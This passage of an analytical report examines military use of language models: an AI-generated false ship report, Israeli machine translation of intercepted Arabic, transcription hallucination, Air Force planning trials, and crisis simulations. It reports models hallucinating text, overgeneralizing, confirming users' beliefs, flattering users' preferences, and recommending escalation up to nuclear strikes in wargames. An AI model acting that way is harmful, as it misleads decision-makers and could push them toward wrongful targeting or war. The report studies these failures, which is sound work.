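A thesis from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, compared two models with a human team and found that they matched the team's judgements in 60% and 53% of cases. These figures are too low to let either model replace the team, but they measure agreement rather than accuracy, and the team may be wrong when a model disagrees with it. It would also help to know how often two human teams agree with each other. A model that matched the team in 60% of cases would look quite respectable if human teams agreed 65% of the time, but dangerous if they agreed 95% of the time.

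Summaries are easier to check because a reviewer can compare them with the original text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries from ten models for claims broader than those in the papers, such as "the treatment works" in place of "patients in this trial improved". The odds of such a claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Asking the models to be accurate didn't fix the problem. An intelligence summary that overgeneralizes in this way would turn "one intercept mentions pumps" into a statement about the ship.

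Sourcing is also a weak point. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, including missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. The team tested free consumer products, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger, so error rates today are surely lower. But sourcing errors are harder to catch in intelligence work, because far fewer people can look up an intercept than a news story.

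Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites two studies from early 2026 of people who read a chatbot's output. In the first, Shaw and Nave at the Wharton business school gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of consulting a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to get some questions wrong. Compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The researchers didn't tell participants which answers were wrong, so the article overstates the result when it says that people relied on the chatbot even when they knew it was wrong.

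The second study is closer to an analyst's work. Batista and Griffiths at Princeton asked people to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers while a chatbot supplied more examples. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted what the person already believed, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". People who received unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often. Neither study used trained intelligence analysts, who learn to look for evidence against their own theories and might do better. But an analyst who already suspects a ship and asks a chatbot about its cargo is in much the same position as the people in the Princeton experiment.

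### The response in Congress

On 19 September, the day after CNN's story, Kalaycı (2026) reported in *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had called for an investigation. They wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to the facts. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the letter at length. In the letter, the senators discuss the ship and the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and ask whether there have been other significant undisclosed failures.

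The senators blamed a policy of putting speed ahead of governance, and criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25. Ornedo's account supports part of this. CNN's sources described the military's AI push as decentralised, with offices using different tools and no single standard for verifying the output. Hegseth had promised in January to "unleash experimentation", and an analyst trying out a chatbot on a ship's manifest was arguably an example of that.

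The proposed remedy, tradecraft standards strong enough to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", is less convincing. No standard has ever prevented all human errors, and an office that made this promise would either stop using the tools or stop admitting mistakes. A more practical rule would require each report to disclose any model's part in its findings, and a named person to compare those findings with the original sources before release. Stricter rules could then apply to any report that might lead to an attack or a boarding.

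In late October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, raised the episode again in a letter to President Trump. Wilkinson reports that they were mainly concerned with Trump's own conversations with Grok, but cited the ship as a near miss that could easily have led to war with China. They asked for a private briefing by 11 November on matters including how the White House keeps records of AI prompts and responses. All five lawmakers belonged to the minority party, which can ask for investigations but has little power to force them. As of early December, no inspector general is publicly known to have opened an inquiry into the ship.

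### People caught it, and people make the same mistakes

Defenders of the technology can fairly reply that the system worked, because officials examined the evidence before deciding whether to use force, and nobody boarded the ship. Officials checked most carefully before the most serious step, which is reasonable because more depended on it.

How reassuring this is depends on why they checked the underlying sources. If a routine procedure requires someone to open them before any boarding, it will probably catch the next false report, but if one officer happened to find the report odd, the outcome was mostly luck. CNN's account doesn't make clear which happened. The late discovery is not encouraging, because once aircraft are flying there is pressure to continue and little time to read. The public learned of this error because somebody caught it, and an uncaught one might look like an ordinary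 operation that found nothing.

Analysts also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 American intelligence concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed it for weeks. China eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and inspectors found no such chemicals. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike on the Minab school. The coverage of the 2026 ship also contains a small human error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had produced the report, but in CNN's version the analyst wrote the report and other officials discovered the problem.

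The *Yinhe* case is a good reason not to blame the chatbot for everything, but it also shows the value of moving slowly. The two governments had weeks to argue, and the search took place with China's agreement. In 2026 the error surfaced just before an armed boarding. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and speed matters even if the model is no worse than a person. Suppose an analyst reads ten manifests a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, or one every 100 days. With a chatbot, the same analyst might get through 500 a day, which at the same error rate would produce a false alarm every two days. A model twice as accurate as the analyst would still raise 25 times as many false alarms. Unless the military also adds people to check them, each alarm will get less attention than the *Yinhe* did.

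## Translating intercepted Arabic for the Israeli military

During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and voice messages it had collected through mass surveillance. The Associated Press (AP) reported this in February 2025, after interviewing six current and former members of the army and reading internal company documents. The military could cross-check the transcripts and translations with its own targeting systems. One intelligence officer told AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

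A commander who knows no Arabic can't check a Hebrew translation against the original, whereas anyone with access to the Chinese ship's manifest could have checked the chatbot's answer against it.

### What the reporting documents

AP's firmest evidence is Microsoft's usage data. In March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI technology nearly 200 times as much as just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, though the starting level may have been very low. The data show heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, which the military bought through Azure, but they don't identify the models. AP's description of what happened to the text comes from an intelligence officer who worked with the systems and used Azure to search for terms and patterns in huge collections of text, for example to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document.

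The Israeli military declined to answer AP's detailed questions about commercial products. It said its AI tools made intelligence more accurate, and that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone call used to identify a target. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which could be true even if the military bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft.

Microsoft did not comment at first. About three months later, according to Fortune, it said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza. This is weak reassurance, because a cloud company can measure how much translation a customer buys more easily than it can tell whether a translated sentence ends up in someone's target file. Microsoft later withdrew some of its services.

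The military was also building its own tools. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was training a large language model on intercepted conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, and the officer who led it had described it in a little-noticed public lecture. The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it was in use yet. Smaller models were already transcribing spoken Arabic and translating it into Hebrew. The army's spokesperson replied only that professionals lead a "rigorous process" to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

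The Israeli military used both commercial software and software it had built itself for much the same work. The officers who described mistakes to reporters generally didn't specify which software had made them, so it would be unfair to blame Microsoft or OpenAI for any particular one.

### From a phone call to a target file

One of the mistakes AP reported involved an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The table shows how that word moves through the pipeline, using an invented call in which a shopkeeper tells his supplier he will bring the payment tonight.

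| Stage | What it produces | What happens to the shopkeeper's call |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Audio, with the time, names and phone numbers | The recording is clear |
| Transcription | Arabic text | The text is correct |
| Translation | Hebrew text | "Payment" becomes "launcher grip" |
| Search and summary | A list of relevant calls, with a short description of each | A search for weapons finds the call; the summary reads "will deliver weapon part tonight" |
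| Cross-check | A match with other information about the same people | Both men's profiles now contain evidence of arms dealing |

The only error was in the translation. The search correctly found a text about weapons, and the summary was faithful to the Hebrew. The Arabic word was ambiguous, so a reader of the transcript could still have worked out the right meaning from the rest of the call. The Hebrew has only one meaning, so someone reading only the translation would not know that the Arabic could be read another way.

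A good translation model will often correct a garbled word in the transcript by inferring the right one from the rest of the sentence. But it does this by choosing a likely word, so it may also replace something unusual that the speaker really said.

The cross-check can also produce circular reporting. An officer told AP that Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely a person is to be a militant, draws partly on intercepted phone calls. If the shopkeeper's mistranslated call has already raised his score, an analyst who checks the call against the score will find that they agree, although both depend on the same mistranslated word.

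### The mistakes that officers described

The Israeli military cites human review as its safeguard, but in the real "payment" case that review nearly failed. The person assigned to verify the translation initially missed the error, and an intelligence officer who happened to be there noticed it. He told AP that the error could have put people who were only talking about payments on target lists.

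The officer also found a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 high school students from one area of Gaza, and the system had treated them as potential militants. He said the list was the only incriminating evidence in those profiles, and that the students might have been wrongly flagged if he hadn't caught the mistake. It isn't clear that translation caused it, but anyone who read Arabic and opened the file should have recognised an exam list within a minute.

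Both accounts come from anonymous testimony and can't establish how common such errors were. AP didn't trace any death to a mistranslation. It also investigated an Israeli airstrike in Lebanon in November 2023 that killed three girls and their grandmother, and a source with knowledge of the strike confirmed it was a mistake. Nobody has publicly linked the strike to a translation. The military denied using AI in the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

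A December 2024 Washington Post investigation suggests that the problems were not isolated. Two former senior military leaders said that an internal audit had found Arabic-processing systems that failed to interpret important slang words and phrases. Another audit found one language tool less accurate than a human officer.

Senior commanders could not easily allow for this, because the reports they received did not show which findings came from software and which from people. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a former official doubted that even the person preparing a report always knew the difference. As with the report on the Chinese ship, information about the source was lost before the text reached the decision-maker.

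### Dialect, phone lines and code words

Arabic speakers write and broadcast in Modern Standard Arabic but talk to each other in regional dialects, which differ in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Most of the Arabic that developers can easily collect is Modern Standard Arabic. The dialects have no standard spelling, so two careful people may transcribe the same sentence differently.

Researchers measure transcription with the word error rate:

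word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

A system that writes many words nobody said can therefore score above 100%.

In *Sada-ASR*, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) tested current systems in October 2026 on standard Arabic and eight dialects. They did not test Palestinian Arabic, and the closest dialects they included were Syrian and Lebanese.

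| System | Standard Arabic | Syrian | Lebanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 7.0% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 8.0% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI gpt-transcribe | 7.6% | 26.9% | 30.4% |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 14.7% | 39.6% | 45.4% |

The researchers work for a company whose competing product came first overall, so some caution is reasonable. Still, every system in the table did far worse on dialect. If errors fell at random, OpenAI's gpt-transcribe would get a ten-word sentence entirely right about 45% of the time in standard Arabic and about 4% in Syrian. Many errors are harmless differences in spelling, but others change a name, a place or a negation. Whisper large-v3 dates from 2023, so its results are probably a better guide to what was available when the Gaza war began.

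*Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) included Palestinian speakers, grouped with Jordanian, Lebanese and Syrian ones. The recordings were made for the study by asking people to describe pictures, so no model had been trained on them. The best system, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-transcribe, had an error rate of 33.6% for the group, and Whisper large-v3 had 53.5%.

Speech from someone describing a picture into a working microphone is also easier to transcribe than a phone call. Traditional phone lines cut off the higher frequencies that help distinguish consonants such as "s" and "f", and callers interrupt each other or walk past traffic. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The lowest error rate was 24% on Levantine speech, the group of dialects that includes Palestinian, but 75% on northern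 Iraqi speech, where the recordings were phone calls. The dialects also differ, so phone audio doesn't explain the whole gap. A reasonable guess is that a good commercial system in late 2026 still gets at least one word in four wrong on a Palestinian phone call.

Code words are a separate problem because their meaning can be unclear even in a perfect transcript. The Washington Post reported that Hamas operatives often used "batikh", or watermelon, to mean a bomb, and that Unit 8200's software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. One person familiar with the system asked, "do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" Suppose 40 conversations in a day mention watermelons and one of them is about a bomb. Flagging all 40 would produce 39 false alarms, and ignoring them all would miss the bomb. To find that one conversation, an analyst would need to know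 who is talking, what they discussed last week and whether watermelons are in season.

### Unit 8200's answer to the dialect problem

Unit 8200 decided to build its own model partly because of the lack of dialect data. The project lead, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said in his lecture that existing language models could process only standard Arabic, and that the military needed one built "on the dialects that hate us". OpenAI had also refused to let the unit install OpenAI's model on an internal, offline system. After October 2023, reservists from technology companies brought the expertise the unit had lacked. The Jerusalem Post reported that the training material included Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic.

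Training on intercepted calls makes technical sense. A security source told +972 Magazine that even a call asking someone to come outside is "gold" for training, because hardly any transcripts of such talk exist online. A model trained on millions of these conversations should handle Palestinian slang much better than one trained mostly on news broadcasts. But the people recorded had no say in this use, and most were not suspected of anything. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using their private conversations to build a tool that could later help cast suspicion on others.

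One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance. Speaking that many words at normal speed would take about 11 million hours. People could have transcribed only a small fraction of that by hand, so if phone calls make up a large share of the data, software must have transcribed most of them. The new model would then have learned from the older software's mistakes, and it might repeat them in more fluent language. The unit has not published any test results that would show whether it does.

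### Text that nobody said

Besides getting words wrong, transcription models can invent whole sentences that correspond to no speech on the recording. Many of them generate text token by token, as chat models do, so they can hallucinate during silence or static.

In the best-known study of the problem, published in 2024, Allison Koenecke and her co-authors ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that appeared nowhere in the audio, and that 38% of these additions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. The rate was higher in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*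 (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can add racial commentary and violent rhetoric. It is not known whether the Israeli military used Whisper, but an invented threat would be especially damaging in a collection of calls that analysts search for threats.

Newer systems still invent text, at least on difficult recordings. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three recent models wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. The paper's remedy reduced the rate to 4.5%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues reduced the rate for Whisper large-v3 from 87% to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech. A simpler precaution is to run a separate program that detects speech and skips the silences, though it will still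 pass a half-audible voice on a bad line to the model.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) treats invented text in the middle of real speech as less of a problem, because reviewers can recognise and remove most of it. That is plausible for a doctor's secretary who reads the transcript while the appointment is still fresh, but much less so for someone who sees only a Hebrew summary. Many people make threats in intercepted calls during a war, so an invented threat wouldn't stand out.

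### Comparing software with linguists

Intelligence agencies use this software because they collect far more speech than people can listen to. If a unit records 10,000 three-minute calls a day, it needs more than 60 linguists working eight-hour shifts to hear each call once. If software picks out the 200 most interesting calls, two linguists can listen to all of them. Most of the other 9,800 calls would have gone unheard without the software too, so for those calls a rough machine translation should be compared with no translation.

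A unit that translates with a language model may decide it needs fewer linguists. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had predicted in a book that within five years technology could replace 80% of intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. The Washington Post reported that under Sariel and other intelligence leaders the unit cut Arabic specialists, and that by October 2023 engineering and technical staff made up 60% of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. The unit therefore chose to create part of its shortage of linguists, and it lost people who could have caught the software's mistakes.

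Linguists also make mistakes. They get tired and don't know every town's slang, and the reviewer in the "payment" case at first accepted the wrong translation on the screen. But a linguist who can't make out a word can write "unclear", replay the recording or ask a colleague from the speaker's region. Transcription software could also mark doubtful words, since it calculates a probability for each one, but the marks help only if they are kept in the translation and summary. A model's error can also affect more calls than a linguist's bad habit, because a model that confuses "payment" with a launcher part may do so in every call where the word comes up, not just those one person handles.

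### When a rough translation is good enough

A rough translation is good enough for deciding what a linguist should listen to first. If the software wrongly flags a harmless call, the linguist loses three minutes. Rough translation is also good enough for broad questions, such as whether people in a town are talking more about food shortages than last month, because errors in single calls matter less across thousands of them. But a model that always mistranslates the same word will still distort the total.

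Machine translation is not good enough when one mistranslated sentence can lead to a person's imprisonment or death. In the West Bank, according to +972 Magazine, commanders could read intercepts in Hebrew without going through Unit 8200's language centres, and choose suspects for arrest from lists that kept growing. One source said that sometimes a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month". Israeli intelligence sources considered the number of arrests a more pressing problem than the accuracy of the models, but accuracy matters more when a vague suspicion is enough to detain someone. Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for six months at a time, without trial and on undisclosed evidence, so the person who spoke on the phone gets no chance to correct the translation.

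The Israeli rule that an Arabic speaker must review translations used for targeting is sound, but a reviewer who starts from the machine's Hebrew is likely to read its meaning into the Arabic. AP reported that listening to the original audio takes an extra step. A stricter rule would require the reviewer to listen to the audio and write down what the caller said before seeing the machine's version. This might take 15 minutes for a three-minute call.

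## Planning: what wargame and staff experiments found

A military planning staff turns a commander's aim into orders for units. The officers summarise the situation, propose several courses of action (outline plans for reaching the aim), compare them, and draft orders for the one the commander picks. Each step produces text, so a language model can attempt all of them. In 2023, analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense that chatbots could in theory draft detailed operations orders.

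Suppose a brigade has to get 300 trucks across a river with two bridges. A model could summarise the engineers' reports, propose using one bridge or both, compare the plans by time and risk, and write the movement order. If its plan sends 60-tonne vehicles over a bridge built for 40 tonnes, an engineer can show that the plan is wrong. But if a neighbouring country's troops are watching from the far bank, the staff must also decide whether to warn them, ignore them or drive them off, and engineering data can't settle that. The US Air Force's trials have mostly tested whether plans would work, while academic researchers have used invented crises to test how much force models recommend.

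### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead a planning project called Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) described it as a prototype for speeding up large-scale planning. Scale AI provides agents, Microsoft provides language models, and Anduril provides Lattice, a platform that combines data from drones and other sensors. The American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to receive it first, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One (2025) lists the intended uses as campaign development, strategic assessment and allocating resources across a theatre.

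MeriTalk quotes a contract announcement for Thunderforge in which agents "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". This probably means that one agent proposes a plan, others play out the enemy's response, and the planning agent revises its draft. A staff could repeat this process hundreds of times overnight, which no human wargame can match. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated enemy is. If it gives in too easily, bold plans will keep winning, and the hundreds of repetitions will make them look well tested. No evaluation of Thunderforge's plans appears to be public.

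### The Air Force's planning trials

The Air Force has been more open about its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software companies and an Air Force team build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The organisers then compare the tools' results with those of unaided crews.

In DASH 1, held in April 2025, crews had to decide which actions were possible, allowed and desirable in situations ranging from attacks to rescues. They worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews decided seven times as fast with the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid options, with an error rate similar to people's.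 Because the unaided round came first, practice may explain some of the gain.

In DASH 2, held that summer, software and human crews chose a weapon for each target. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the crews produced three in 16 minutes. Not all ten would have worked. A Space Force general who helps run the trials gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. The target, aircraft and range in such a plan can all be right, so an officer would find the mistake only by checking the weather against the sensor. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

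According to the same article's calculation, the software was about 400 times as fast per plan, but that figure excludes the time spent checking the plans. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the job takes about ten minutes. That is still roughly five times as many plans per minute as the unaided crew produced.

AI planning tools can produce more options than an officer has time to check. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, and an officer who spent a minute on each option would need 100 hours to check all 6,000. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and the organisers thought a single fix would have raised this above 90%. Even at 90%,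 600 of the 6,000 options would be invalid. DefenseScoop reported that the tools could also rank their options by how well they fitted the commander's intent, so an officer would probably read only the top few.

The most impressive figures came from DASH 3, a September 2025 experiment in which American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems that combined air, sea, space and cyber operations. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software wrote courses of action in under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people. The best tool's plans were workable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans.

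Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot under pressure but the best software retained. The company behind the top tool had also tidied every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. A headquarters receiving conflicting reports during an operation won't have its data prepared in this way. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan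 that units can carry out.

The 97% figure also compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and it comes from a simulation that couldn't fully include weather. Staff had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Weather had spoiled plans in DASH 2, so DASH 3 can't show whether developers had fixed that problem. Observers saw no hallucinations, but the Air Force hasn't specified which tools used language models, and conventional planning software doesn't hallucinate in the same way.

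Even so, a tool that drafts mostly workable plans in a minute is useful to an officer who has time to improve them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the trial as a sceptic, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, September 2026) describes the latest trial, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. It gives no figures for speed or workable plans. Ohlund says the series is now moving to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The share of workable plans is a much weaker measure of the quality of advice on such problems, because ignoring the troops on the far bank and driving them off may both be workable.

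### Escalation in the first crisis simulations

Escalation means raising the level of a conflict, for example from threats to attacks. Escalation bias is a tendency to recommend more force than a reference group would in the same situation. Researchers usually measure it by giving a model a list of actions, ranking those actions by severity, and recording which ones the model picks. If the reference group is another model, the comparison can show which model is more aggressive, but not that either is too aggressive.

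Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run eight invented countries for 14 turns. The same model controlled all eight. On each turn, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training on human preferences. Each model played ten times from each of three opening situations, which makes 150 simulations. The researchers scored every action with a formula:

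score = 2ˣ − 4, where x runs from 1 (de-escalation) to 6 (nuclear attack)

An action can score −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 or 60. A country that takes one calming step, makes one show of strength and launches one conventional attack scores −2 + 4 + 28 = 30 for the turn.

None of the models showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without any attack or invasion. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons, in roughly one of every 500 to 1,000 actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. GPT-4-Base used them in about 7% of its actions, once with the reasoning "We have it! Let's use it." Training on human preferences, which GPT-4-Base lacked, evidently made a large difference. In some runs, the escalation score also rose by more than half in a single turn without an obvious warning,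 which would make such a model hard to supervise.

The prompts in this game gave some countries the goal of overturning the world order, so those countries had a reason to fight even when the game opened peacefully. The game also had no human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise an American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia vessels faced a US carrier group. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams playing the same two-move game, with 80 games for each set-up.

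The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 actions. There was no clear difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. On the rest, the models were not consistently more aggressive. All three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon pick targets.

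In some games, the briefing said the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and it may have given the most weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list. But an officer who adds a cautious instruction still needs to check that it has the intended effect.

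The models also simulated the discussion within each team, which the researchers described as a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. This lack of disagreement is a serious weakness for planning, because a good staff includes someone who tells the commander that the plan won't work.

### Different answers to the same question

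Inconsistency means that a model gives materially different advice when someone asks it the same thing again. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, adapted the Taiwan game and let models answer in their own words. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models, running 20 simulations for each and collecting 20 answers per simulation. Software then compared every pair of answers for similarity of meaning:

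inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over all 190 pairs

Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. To interpret the scores in between, the researchers altered ordinary texts and measured the change. Swapping in synonyms produced a score of 0.08, reordering the sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign of some real difference in meaning. All five models varied far more than synonyms or reordering could explain, and GPT-4 varied the most.

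Some of this variation comes from the random choice among likely tokens, which a user can turn off by setting a control called temperature to zero. Even at that setting, the advice changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording caused more variation than the random choice had.

It is dangerous for an officer to ask a model once and treat the answer as settled, because the model might recommend something else if asked again. This variety is helpful when the officer wants many ideas.

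### A benchmark for foreign policy advice

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions instead of long games, which makes the test easier to repeat whenever a new model comes out. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, led the work with Scale AI, which won the Thunderforge contract the same month the benchmark appeared. The paper warns against using off-the-shelf models for high-stakes decisions without testing them for the specific job.

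Experts wrote 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Seven models answered 66,473 questions made by swapping different countries into these scenarios. Researchers calculated the share of each model's answers that recommended each type of response, giving every scenario equal weight. In the escalation scenarios, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained.

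Llama 3.1 8B also recommended force much more often than Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same family. A unit that chose the smaller model because it runs on a laptop in the field might expect somewhat weaker writing without realizing that the advice could also be more aggressive.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers also depended on which options it was given. With a choice between force and no force, it often chose force. When it was also given the middle option of threatening force, it mostly chose that. A planner who lists only "attack" and "do nothing" may therefore get a recommendation to attack from a model that would have recommended a threat if that had been listed.

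Advice also depended on the country receiving it. In the two-option questions, three models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States and Britain, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern largely held in the scenarios that all five countries shared. It might reflect how the training text describes these countries. The benchmark has no correct answers and force is sometimes justified, so the difference doesn't prove that the advice was wrong. But an American staff that uses one of these models both to predict China's actions and to advise its own commander could underestimate China's willingness to fight and overstate the case for American force.

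### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The models in those studies are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though all three have since been overtaken. Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had them play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne measured escalation on a hidden scale, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

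At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller weapons for battlefield use, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and in two of those cases a rule that simulated accidents had raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when the game had a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest moves was 175, which is nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight games. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have considered it cautious, yet real planning staffs nearly always work to a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may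 not explain the whole change.

The 95% figure is less informative than it looks, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions would usually have lost. The briefing also described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. No human experts played under the same rules, and many people might also have used nuclear weapons if that could win them the game. Twenty-one games are too few to give precise rates.

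Comparisons between models under the same rules are more useful. In one alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, and their game ended in 16 turns. This difference matters for any system like Thunderforge that tests plans against simulated enemies. A plan to apply pressure slowly could look safe against one model and disastrous against another, and neither result would show how a real government would respond.

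### Sycophancy and the wording of a question

Sycophancy is the usual name for a model's tendency to agree with its user. To measure it, a tester asks the same question many times, changing only the opinion that the user expresses:

sycophancy = share recommending a plan when the user favours it − share recommending it when the user opposes it

Suppose a model recommends a night raid in 70 of 100 answers when the colonel likes the idea and in 40 of 100 when the colonel doesn't, a difference of 30 percentage points. Some of that shift might be reasonable, because an experienced colonel's view can be good evidence. Testers should therefore state the opinion without reasons or rank, so that the model gets no new information. None of the five crisis studies measured sycophancy. This is a significant gap, because a staff officer often knows which plan the commander prefers and may include that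 in the prompt.

Wording can also steer the advice when the user expresses no opinion. Suppose a neighbouring country's patrol boat stops a brigade's supply barge on a border river. One officer gives a model the report and asks how the brigade should respond to the delay of its barge. The model might suggest phoning the other side's liaison officer. Another officer gives it the same report, but asks how the brigade should respond to the seizure of its barge and adds that the commander must decide by 0600. The model might then suggest sending two armed boats before dawn.

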